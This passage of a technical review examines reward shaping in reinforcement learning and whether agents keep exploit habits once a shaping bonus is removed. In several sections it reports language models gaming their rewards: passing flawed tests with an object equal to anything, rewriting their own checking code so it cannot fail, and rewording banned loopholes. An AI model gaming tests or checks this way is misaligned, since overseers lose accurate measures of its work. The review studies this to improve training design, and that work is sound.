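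#### Whether a milestone can pay twice

The pointer moves on after each match, which normally prevents a milestone from being rewarded twice. But in the published pseudocode, it never moves past the last milestone, so an agent that repeats the final action could earn that milestone's reward again. Each repeat would also raise the count of milestones reached. Letting the pointer move past the end of the list would fix this.

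The count matters because it affects the reward for every step in a failed run. Each step earns k/K, where k is the number of milestones reached and K is the total number of milestones, and a step that matches a milestone also earns half its similarity to that milestone. In a successful run, only the steps that match a milestone earn a milestone reward. The program multiplies these rewards by a weight that starts at 0.3 and adds them to the task reward, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

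If the count works correctly, a step in a failed run can earn at most 0.3 × (1 + 0.5) = 0.45. A step in a successful run earns at least 1, apart from any penalty for invalid formatting. Steps in successful runs therefore earn more than steps in failed ones when the learner compares steps from eight attempts at the same task and reinforces those with above-average rewards.

The flaw in the pseudocode could reverse this order. Suppose a task has four milestones, and the agent matches a milestone on each of its 20 steps by repeating the last action, but still fails the task. The count of matches reaches 20, and the final step earns about 0.3 × (20/4 + 0.5) = 1.65, which is more than the 1.3 that a step in a successful run can earn at most.

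#### Results and ablations

The table gives success rates for a model with 7 billion parameters. AndroidWorld contains the kind of phone tasks used in training, while MobileMiniWob++ tests the agent on smaller tasks in a different app.

| Training reward | AndroidWorld | MobileMiniWob++ |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 32.8% | 57.6% |
| Task success only | 39.7% | 51.1% |
| GPT-4o score for each step | 36.2% | 58.8% |
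| Fixed milestones written by people | 41.4% | 63.0% |
| ADMIRE | 44.0% | 61.1% |

AndroidWorld has 116 tasks, so the gap between ADMIRE and rewarding success alone is five tasks. On the hardest tasks, the success rates were 19.0% with ADMIRE, 9.5% with the success reward alone and 14.3% without training. These percentages fit 4, 2 and 3 successes out of 21 tasks, which are too few to show that ADMIRE is especially helpful on long tasks.

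Updating the milestones made little difference to the larger model. Averaged over both benchmarks, it succeeded 52.6% of the time with updated milestones and 52.2% with fixed ones. A 3-billion-parameter model gained more, scoring 44.3% with updated milestones and 42.0% with fixed ones. In one note-deleting task, an agent trained on fixed milestones often reached the first two but rarely the later ones, because its route no longer matched the list.

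Zheng and colleagues also changed the reward one part at a time. Removing the k/K reward from failed runs lowered performance the most, and adding it to successful runs also lowered performance. Partial credit therefore seems most useful when the agent has no other sign of progress.

The milestone weight falls by 1% per round, as 0.3 × 0.99ᵉ after e rounds, so it halves about every 69 rounds and never reaches zero. When the weight was kept constant, success on MobileMiniWob++ was slightly higher, at 62.0%. The researchers suggest that the milestones stayed useful because they changed with the agent. The small initial weight may also explain why removing the decay did no harm, since success already earned more than any normal failure and there was little distortion to remove. Performance declined when the researchers started the weight at 0.9, so a larger weight could still cause trouble.

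### Rewarding behaviour only when the answer is right

Another repair makes the shaping reward depend on success. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a 4-billion-parameter model that learned to answer questions by searching for information. The main reward, F1, measures from 0 to 1 how much the model's answer overlaps with the correct one. Verma added a reward for basing answers on the search results and penalties for excessive searches, repeated queries and invalid tool calls.

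At first, the program added these terms together. By step 1,000, the training reward had reached about 0.50, but the share of exactly correct answers had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. The model had learned to write responses that looked careful but were less often correct. Training later collapsed, and doubling the permitted response length did not prevent another collapse.

Verma then multiplied the behaviour terms by a gate that depends on F1:

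reward = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × A.

Here A is the sum of the behaviour terms, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The gate is 0 for a completely wrong answer, so good behaviour earns no reward unless the answer is at least partly right. The gate is 0.31 for an F1 of 0.5 and 0.73 for a fully correct answer.

In the corridor of 50 checkpoints, a gate like this would remove the incentive to collect every bonus and never finish, but it wouldn't remove the incentive to take the detour in the original maze. If the agent received the checkpoint bonus of 1 on reaching the goal, the detour would be worth 10.05, still more than the direct route's 9.51. A gate also doesn't limit repetition. An agent could loop many times and then finish to collect all the bonuses, so a repeatable milestone also needs the once-only rule.

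Because A includes the penalties, Verma's formula also removes the penalty for excessive searching when an answer is completely wrong. Applying the gate only to the positive terms would avoid this.

Training without the gate gave worse results, and training on F1 alone collapsed while the model made needless searches. These results support using both the behaviour terms and the gate, but none of Verma's tests that removed a single behaviour term had finished.

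The gate also works only if the model gets some answers right. If F1 is nearly always zero, the model gets no guidance, which is the problem shaping was meant to solve. Verma suggests training on worked examples first, giving partial credit or starting with easier tasks. Unlike the gate, ADMIRE rewards progress in failed runs, but it keeps those rewards below the reward for success.

### Penalties for rerunning commands

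*Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to fix software and work in a command-line terminal. The agent first writes a plan with stages such as reproducing a bug and testing the fix. Lean, a language for checking formal proofs, combines the conditions for completing each stage. Code checks some conditions directly, and a language model judges the rest.

An agent may be able to exploit this judge. Suppose a stage requires the agent to make repeated attempts to fix and retest the program. The agent can run the same test several times without changing the program, and the judge may count this as repeated attempts. The transcript contains the whole history, but the judge can still misread it.

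Wang and colleagues therefore added a penalty for steps that match any of six patterns:

- running the same command for the third time in a row;
- running a command that does nothing or only waits;
- printing fixed text;
- running a script that only prints fixed text;
- taking a step without any action before the end of the task;
- rerunning a command in the same stage without having changed anything.

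An agent can still retest after each real change. Avoiding a penalty earns no bonus, so the agent can't accumulate reward from this term by repeating an action. But the rules can miss variations, such as a trivial edit between tests.

The program gives a successful run a reward of 1 and a failed run −1. It then adjusts the reward for the steps in each stage, adding 0.5 if the stage was completed and subtracting 0.5 if it failed. In a failed run, the adjustment is 0.2 instead. Without a repetition penalty, the worst step in a successful run therefore earns 0.5 and the best step in a failed run earns −0.8. The penalty lowers a step's reward to −1 unless it is already lower, so repeating a command in a failed stage of a failed run, where steps already earn −1.2, lowers the reward no further.

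The program uses the stage rewards and penalties only when no attempts at a task succeed or when at least 75% do. Otherwise, it uses only the final result, which already gives the learner a useful contrast between successes and failures.

Wang and colleagues tested the penalty by training a 9-billion-parameter model for 30 steps with and without it. The model solved 56.0% of 500 software problems with the penalty and 49.4% without it, compared with 44.0% before training. Without the penalty, repeated commands rose by 66.8% from their level before training, and the agent made 18.7% more tool calls than the one trained with the penalty. The penalised agent almost never repeated commands in this way. It also solved 33 more problems, which suggests that the penalty made it better at the task.

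The annotation process, including the judge, still makes errors. Wang and colleagues checked 1,200 runs with another language model and found that 4.84% of the stage rewards were wrong. The most common cause was the judge's context limit of 16,384 tokens, which sometimes cut off part of the stage being judged.

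## Whether agents keep exploit habits after the shaping is removed

Once the shaping weight reaches zero, stepping in and out of the maze checkpoint gives no reward, and the direct route is the best policy again. An agent that has practised this loop for thousands of episodes may still repeat it. There is little evidence on how often this happens, but it suggests that agents can abandon an exploit when a behaviour with higher reward is easy to find, and may never abandon it otherwise.

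### Whether the loop still pays

An agent that keeps looping after an annealing schedule ends may still be trained on reward for looping. An exponential schedule leaves a small shaping weight in place, a replay buffer may still hold old rewards, and the designer may have overlooked a second repeatable bonus. In these cases the designer has to fix the reward. If the agent is no longer trained on any reward for looping, the problem is in the learning, and changing the shaping weight again won't help.

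In *Optimistic Policy Regularization*, Pham, Vaze and Chin (2026) give their agent a bonus for actions that are more common in its own best episodes than in its recent behaviour. The bonus decays linearly to zero, after which it no longer affects which policy is best. But as they point out, decay does not undo the updates the agent made while the bonus was active, or give it the parameters it would have had without the bonus. They base this point on logic rather than measurement, so it leaves open how much the old updates matter.

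### Why a table-based learner recovers in the end

For a learner that keeps its Q-values in a table, theory gives a fairly complete answer. After each move, Q-learning changes one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

where α is the learning rate. Past rewards affect later behaviour only through the numbers in the table. When the designer removes the shaping, the agent is therefore in the same position as a new agent whose table happens to start at those numbers. The usual convergence result for Q-learning holds for any starting table. If the agent keeps trying every action in every state, and the learning rate falls in a suitable way, the agent ends up with an optimal policy however long it spent looping.

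For potential-based shaping, Wiewiora showed that a learner that receives the shaping reward and starts with the table Q₀ makes the same updates as an unshaped learner that starts with Q₀ + Φ, provided both have the same experience. If their tables have changed by equal amounts so far, their errors on the next move are equal. The shaped learner's error includes the shaping reward γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), and the other learner's error includes the same two terms because its values for s′ and s started higher by Φ(s′) and Φ(s). The tables therefore change by equal amounts again, and the same reasoning applies to every later move.

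In any state s, the unshaped learner's Q-values are all higher than the shaped learner's by Φ(s), so both learners rank the actions the same way. They also choose actions with the same probabilities if their selection rule depends only on the differences between a state's Q-values, as all the common rules for adding random exploration do.

The same algebra gives the effect of removing potential-based shaping partway through training. Suppose the shaped learner has converged, so its table holds the optimal task values minus Φ(s). Without the shaping reward, the error on the next optimal move is

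Φ(s) − γΦ(s′),

which is the shaping reward with its sign reversed. For a while the agent learns as if the designer were penalising progress. The table corrects itself eventually, but the designer can avoid the disturbance by adding Φ(s) to every entry for state s at the moment of removal.

An exploitable bonus has no potential function to add back, so the agent has to unlearn the loop by experience, which can take an extremely long time. Suppose the maze agent has never reached the goal, its value table started at zero, and the loop has a value of 49.75 when the bonus stops. The values around the loop then shrink towards zero but never fall below it. The highest-valued action in each cell still leads towards the checkpoint, so the agent can reach the goal only through random exploration.

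Suppose each cell offers four actions and the agent picks one at random on 10% of its moves. On the direct route, where the stored values point back to the checkpoint, it makes the correct move with a probability of 0.025, so it makes all six correct moves in a row about once in four billion attempts. A new agent with an empty table chooses evenly among the four actions and succeeds about once in 4,096 attempts. Wandering routes improve the odds for both agents, but the new one is still far more likely to succeed. Starting again is therefore better than relying on the old agent to recover in the limit.

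Wiewiora warns that an agent whose starting values are below the optimal values may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to find the goal. In an environment without randomness, starting values above the optimal ones reduce this to polynomial time, because the agent lowers its estimate of any action that earns less than expected and then tries another. An exploit leaves the agent's value estimates too high around the loop and too low everywhere else. Müller and Kudenko found that starting values affected learning speed even in a 25-by-25 grid with a perfect potential.

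A small time penalty would help the maze agent. If the task reward also included −0.01 per move, looping forever would have a true value of −1. The agent's estimate for the loop would fall below zero after about 390 moves if each update fully replaced the old estimate, and would take longer at a normal learning rate. Actions the agent had never tried would still have a value of zero, so they would then rank above the loop.

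*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) objects that shaping and starting values have the same effect only under "unrealistically strict conditions", since the result assumes both learners see the same sequence of samples. The matching action probabilities largely answer this objection for tabular learners, because they make every sequence of experience equally likely for both. Neural networks are a more serious limit, because a designer can't set a network's output for one state without changing it for others, and the convergence result no longer applies.

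### Why a network may stay in the loop

Many deep-learning agents adjust their policy directly. Training makes an action more likely if it led to a higher return than the critic estimated, and less likely if it led to a lower one. Suppose the agent still loops in every episode after the bonus is removed, so every episode has a task return of zero. Once the critic's outdated estimates have also fallen to zero, no action does better or worse than estimated, so training stops changing the policy and the agent keeps looping.

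The agent may stop looping in the short period before the critic adjusts. During that time, each step into the checkpoint earns 1 less than the critic estimated, so training makes that step less likely. Whether the agent leaves the side passage in time depends on how fast the policy learns compared with the critic. Some programs have no critic and instead compare several attempts at the same task, which is common in training language models. If all the attempts loop, they all earn zero from the first round after removal, so the program learns nothing from comparing them.

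Exploration is also weaker in a network that has settled on one behaviour. If it gives each correct move on the direct route a probability of 0.001, the chance of making six in a row is 10⁻¹⁸. A table-based agent that makes a fixed share of its moves at random keeps a small chance of escaping the exploit, but training can remove the randomness from a policy network.

### Switching from dense to sparse rewards

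*From Sparse to Dense* (Park, Yang and colleagues, 2025) includes the most direct test of removing a shaping reward early. The sparse reward was for reaching a goal, and the dense reward added potential-based shaping that rose as the agent got closer. The paper mainly studies agents that explore with the sparse reward first and receive the dense one later. For comparison, some agents started with the dense reward and switched to the sparse one after roughly one, two or three twelfths of training. Other agents kept one reward throughout.

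The table gives their final scores, which are comparable only within a row. The last column lists the three switch times in order.

| Task | Sparse only | Dense kept | Dense, then sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | 0.00 | 64.23 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00 |
| Cart-pole with a target | 0.14 | 3.88 | 1.55, 0.38, 0.97 |
| Lunar lander | 142.50 | 139.68 | 140.75, 130.63, 142.37 |
| Cross maze, goal 0 | 64.94 | 67.32 | 60.57, 62.88, 63.96 |
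| Cross maze, goal 1 | 57.82 | 69.46 | 55.66, 57.31, 51.95 |
| Cross maze, goal 2 | 57.26 | 57.54 | 55.15, 57.25, 54.47 |
| Playroom maze | 17.50 | 18.91 | 16.06, 17.22, 17.59 |

The starkest result came from the robot arm, which scored 64.23 when it kept the dense reward and 0.00 when it lost it, at every switch time tested. An exploit habit probably doesn't explain the drop, because agents that had only ever received the sparse reward also scored 0.00, and the dense reward was potential-based, so it offered no profitable loop to exploit. More likely, the arm had not learned to reach the target reliably before the switch, so it almost never earned a reward afterward and lost what it had learned.

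Two details of the method may have made the problem worse. The published algorithm stores the combined reward in the replay buffer, so after the switch the arm would have trained on a mixture of old and new rewards. Something like the sign reversal in the table-based case could also happen in a network, with the first updates after the switch pushing the arm away from the target.

Luo and colleagues' robot arm did well after a similar switch. It could already touch the block regularly when its dense reward ended.

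The only sign of lasting harm is in the mazes, where agents that lost the dense reward scored lower than agents that never had it in 11 of 12 comparisons. Most of the gaps are small (one is 0.01), and the largest is about six points. The comparisons are also far from independent, because three of the four maze rows come from different goals in a single maze. On cart-pole, all three switched groups beat the agents without shaping, which suggests that some of the early benefit survived. Park and colleagues measured task performance rather than exploits, so even a real deficit in the mazes could have causes other than lingering exploit habits.

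### Unlearning a policy that always exploits

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence to the contrary. In its small grid environment, an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each box, so it can earn more by blocking the camera with one box and then getting both into the hole. Agents learned to do this with ordinary training.

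The paper's method, also called MONA, removes the incentive for such multi-step plans. The agent learns only from the reward for its current move, so rewards that arrive later can't reinforce blocking the camera. To make up for the lost foresight, an overseer scores how useful each move is for the rest of the task. In this experiment, the researchers calculated the scores from a policy that already did the task properly.

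To test whether the method could undo an exploit as well as prevent one, the researchers started a neural network from a policy that always blocked the camera. Training removed the behaviour and taught the agent to push in a single box, in about as many steps as training an agent from scratch. They plotted the best of three runs and reported that the others looked similar.

This is good evidence that a network can abandon an exploit it has fully learned, with little or no delay compared with a new network. But the conditions were unusually favourable. The new reward correctly guided the agent on every move, while an agent that loses its shaping reward usually gets less guidance than before. The agent also learned from one move at a time, so old estimates of future reward could not keep the exploit attractive. And the grid was only four cells wide, so the agent could easily find alternatives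 by chance.

The biggest difference between the robot arm and the camera-blocking agent is that, after the change, the arm almost never reached its reward, while the camera-blocking agent got useful feedback at every step. A designer worried about an exploit habit could therefore temporarily replace the exploitable bonus with a potential-based one, rather than remove all guidance at once, though neither experiment tested this.

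### What early training does to a network

Early experience can have a lasting effect on a neural network even when the reward doesn't change. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated four-legged robot to run. In one version, they updated the network 100,000 times on the robot's first 100 moves before normal training began. The robot had still not recovered after almost a million more moves.

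No designer would train like that, but a robot also performed poorly under a milder version, in which its network made nine updates per move instead of the usual one. The researchers then gave its replay buffer to a new network with random weights, which learned quickly and came close to the best possible performance. The first robot had therefore collected good enough data, but its own network could not learn from them.

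Nikishin and colleagues based a remedy on this. At regular intervals, they reset the last layers of the network, or all of it, to random weights and kept the replay buffer. The agent got worse for a short time after each reset and then usually recovered. On a set of simulated control tasks, the typical score rose from 501 to 656 for one standard method and from 569 to 762 for another, which learned from images. Emptying the buffer at each reset was very harmful.

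Resetting the network is a natural thing to try on an agent that keeps looping, but whether it works depends on what is in the replay buffer. If the stored rewards include the shaping, the new network will learn that reaching the checkpoint is rewarded, so the program has to recalculate each reward without the shaping. The buffer also has to contain some behavior better than looping. The running robot's failed attempts included useful movements, but an agent that has only circled the checkpoint has no route to the goal in its buffer.

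Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020) drew most of their direct evidence in *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* from image classification, because they could control the data precisely. They trained a network for 2,500 passes through a set of labelled photographs. They gave it flawed data for the first 1,000 passes, such as wrong labels that they gradually corrected, and the full, correct data for the remaining 1,500. The network's accuracy on the training images was almost the same as if the data had been correct from the start, but its accuracy on new images was clearly lower and stopped improving.

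They suggest that a network reuses the features it learned early, meaning the aspects of the input it detects, as long as these work reasonably well. To test this, they varied how useful the early features were for the final task. Relevant but imperfect features did the most lasting harm, while nearly useless ones did little, presumably because the network replaced them.

If the same holds for shaping, a badly wrong bonus might have a smaller lasting effect than a plausible one. An agent rewarded for approaching the ball in a football game would learn to detect the ball, and could keep relying on that feature when it should be watching the defenders. The damage might also not show up in the situations the agent trained on. A maze agent could stop looping in every training maze and still head for the checkpoint in a new one.

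The link to reinforcement learning is indirect. Igl and colleagues periodically trained a new network to copy the current agent's outputs, then continued training with the copy. This improved performance in several games, in some cases only on levels the agent had not seen before, which fits the explanation. However, the reward never changed in their experiments or in those of Nikishin and colleagues. Copying also doesn't remove an exploit, because a network that copies a looping agent learns to loop. It can improve what the network detects, but the agent still needs further training on the task reward to change its behavior.

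### Language models after the reward is corrected

In the closest experiment to removing an exploited reward, *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) trained a language model with 14 billion parameters to write code, rewarding it for the share of tests its programs passed. The tests had three deliberate weaknesses. One let the model pass a sorting test by returning an object that Python treats as equal to anything, instead of a sorted list. A second, complete set of tests measured whether the programs worked.

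When the model was rewarded for passing the flawed tests, it learned to exploit them. Its pass rate on those tests rose to 0.86, while its pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 0.49 near step 100, then fell to 0.12. By the end, it cheated in almost two thirds of its solutions.

In a separate experiment, the researchers switched the reward to the complete tests partway through training, which suppressed the visible cheating. When they brought back the flawed tests, the cheating quickly returned. In the main experiment, by contrast, it had risen sharply only over the last 60 steps of training.

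The model had evidently kept something that made the exploit easy to relearn. When the researchers showed it fixed solutions during the period of honest behaviour and asked about them, it could still explain which wrong answers the flawed tests would accept and why. It may have relearned the exploit quickly partly because it had also had more practice at writing code in the required format. A model trained for equally long on the complete tests alone would be a fairer comparison.

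The flawed tests were the model's whole reward, not a shaping term, but the switch, like setting a shaping weight to zero, stopped the exploit from earning reward. The conditions were again favourable because the model earned partial credit for each of the complete tests that a program passed, so even an imperfect honest attempt could bring some reward. A maze agent that stops looping, by contrast, earns nothing until it reaches the goal.

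Because relapse is fast, an agent that seems to have abandoned the exploit may soon return to it if a designer brings the bonus back. A designer might do this because performance dropped after the bonus was removed, or because a second task uses a similar one.

### Exploits that fade or change while they still pay

Other studies of language models follow exploits over time without removing the reward for them. These studies help distinguish a habit from a response to an incentive.

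In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small models to solve programming problems and let them edit the code that checked their answers. At first, both models often tried to rewrite the checks, but their own solutions failed the new checks too. After about 10 steps, they mostly turned to solving the problems honestly. From about step 25, they went back to rewriting the checks, this time replacing them with code that could not fail.

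Honest solutions received little reward in the middle period because the problems were hard. When the researchers used easier problems, one model never went back to cheating, but the other, which solved fewer of them, still did. Limiting how many correct solutions could count towards each update brought the cheating back sooner in both models. An exploit that seems to have disappeared can therefore return if it is still rewarded and the task reward is scarce. This is another reason to reduce a shaping weight all the way to zero, especially when the goal is distant.

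Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tried to close exploits one at a time. Their model proposed strategies in simulated systems of rules, such as those for airline tickets or drug patents, and received higher rewards for better outcomes. Whenever the model found a loophole, the program wrote a rule against it into the model's instructions. A strategy that broke any of these added rules received no reward.

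The researchers continued this for 100 rounds in five of the simulations, and the model kept finding loopholes. Some of its later strategies reused an earlier trick, reworded to comply with the new rules. Many of the rules had banned only the visible form of a strategy and left the trick profitable. Increasing the penalties twentyfold delayed the first loophole but had little effect on the total number.

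A further test suggests that the model kept finding loopholes because they were still rewarded, rather than out of habit. The researchers periodically reset the small set of added weights they were training on top of the original model, which made little difference to how many known loopholes it found. If the behaviour had depended on what those weights had accumulated, the resets should have set it back. For a shaping reward, the equivalent mistake would be to ban one way of looping, such as stepping straight back into the checkpoint, and leave the agent free to take a slightly longer lap.

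Exploits may also spread to other tasks, where removing the original reward might not stop them. Wu and Tang cite Denison and colleagues (2024) for the finding that exploit strategies carry over to new prompts and new evaluation methods. They also cite MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) among studies in which gaming a score led to wider misbehaviour, some of which persisted after training. Beigi and colleagues found that, across stages of training, a model misbehaved more on unrelated evaluations as it better understood how to exploit its tests.

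All this is only loosely relevant to shaping. Unlike a maze agent that learns to loop, a language model has other tasks that its exploit habits could spread to, so a developer who removes a faulty bonus for, say, tool calls should also check the model's behaviour in tasks where it never received that bonus.

### A direct test

No published study appears to have tracked an exploit of a shaping reward from before the reward's removal until long afterwards and compared the agents with matching ones that never received the shaping. The experiment would not be difficult, but it needs a task that agents can eventually learn without shaping. Otherwise, a failure after removal would be as hard to interpret as the robot arm's. It also needs a bonus that agents demonstrably exploit, which rules out potential-based shaping. The checkpoint maze would work, as would the Boat Race track on which Çağatan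 and Zhao's language models learned to step on and off one tile.

The researchers would train three groups with the same settings:

1. The first group receives the exploitable bonus until episode K, by which time most of its agents are looping, and then only the task reward.
2. The second group receives only the task reward from the start.
3. The third group is a copy of the first until episode K. Its agents then get new random weights but keep their replay buffers, with every stored reward recalculated without the bonus.

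A restarted agent with an empty buffer would be the same as a new agent from the second group, so it needs no group of its own. A new agent normally explores a lot at first, while one that has trained for K episodes explores little. To keep this difference from determining the result, the researchers should set exploration to the same level in all three groups when the agents start training on the task reward alone. They should also repeat the comparison without this adjustment, since most designers wouldn't make it.

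The main measurement is the exploit rate, for example the share of episodes in which the agent enters the checkpoint more than once. The researchers should record it separately from task success, because an agent can stop looping without learning to reach the goal. They should also measure it with random exploration switched off, and in mazes the agents have not seen, where the work of Igl and colleagues suggests leftover damage is most likely to appear.

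If the first group's exploit rate soon falls to that of the second, the agents have no lasting habit. If they keep looping while the restarted agents learn the task, the problem is in their weights, and resetting them is the right repair. If the restarted agents also fail but the new agents succeed, the old experience in the buffer is probably the cause. The researchers should also count how many episodes each group needs to reach a given success rate, starting when training on the task reward alone begins. If the first group needs fewer than the second, the shaping was useful despite the exploit.

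Averages could hide the most important result, because a few agents might keep exploiting while the rest recover completely. Even if none of 10 agents keeps exploiting, the true share of agents that do could be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. With none out of 30, the upper limit falls to about 10%.

A final stage could borrow from the experiment of Beigi and colleagues. The researchers would bring back the bonus for agents in the first two groups that had reached the same level of success, and count how many episodes each group took to start looping. Since both groups could already do the task, if the first group started looping sooner, that would be good evidence that its agents had kept some of the exploit after they stopped using it.
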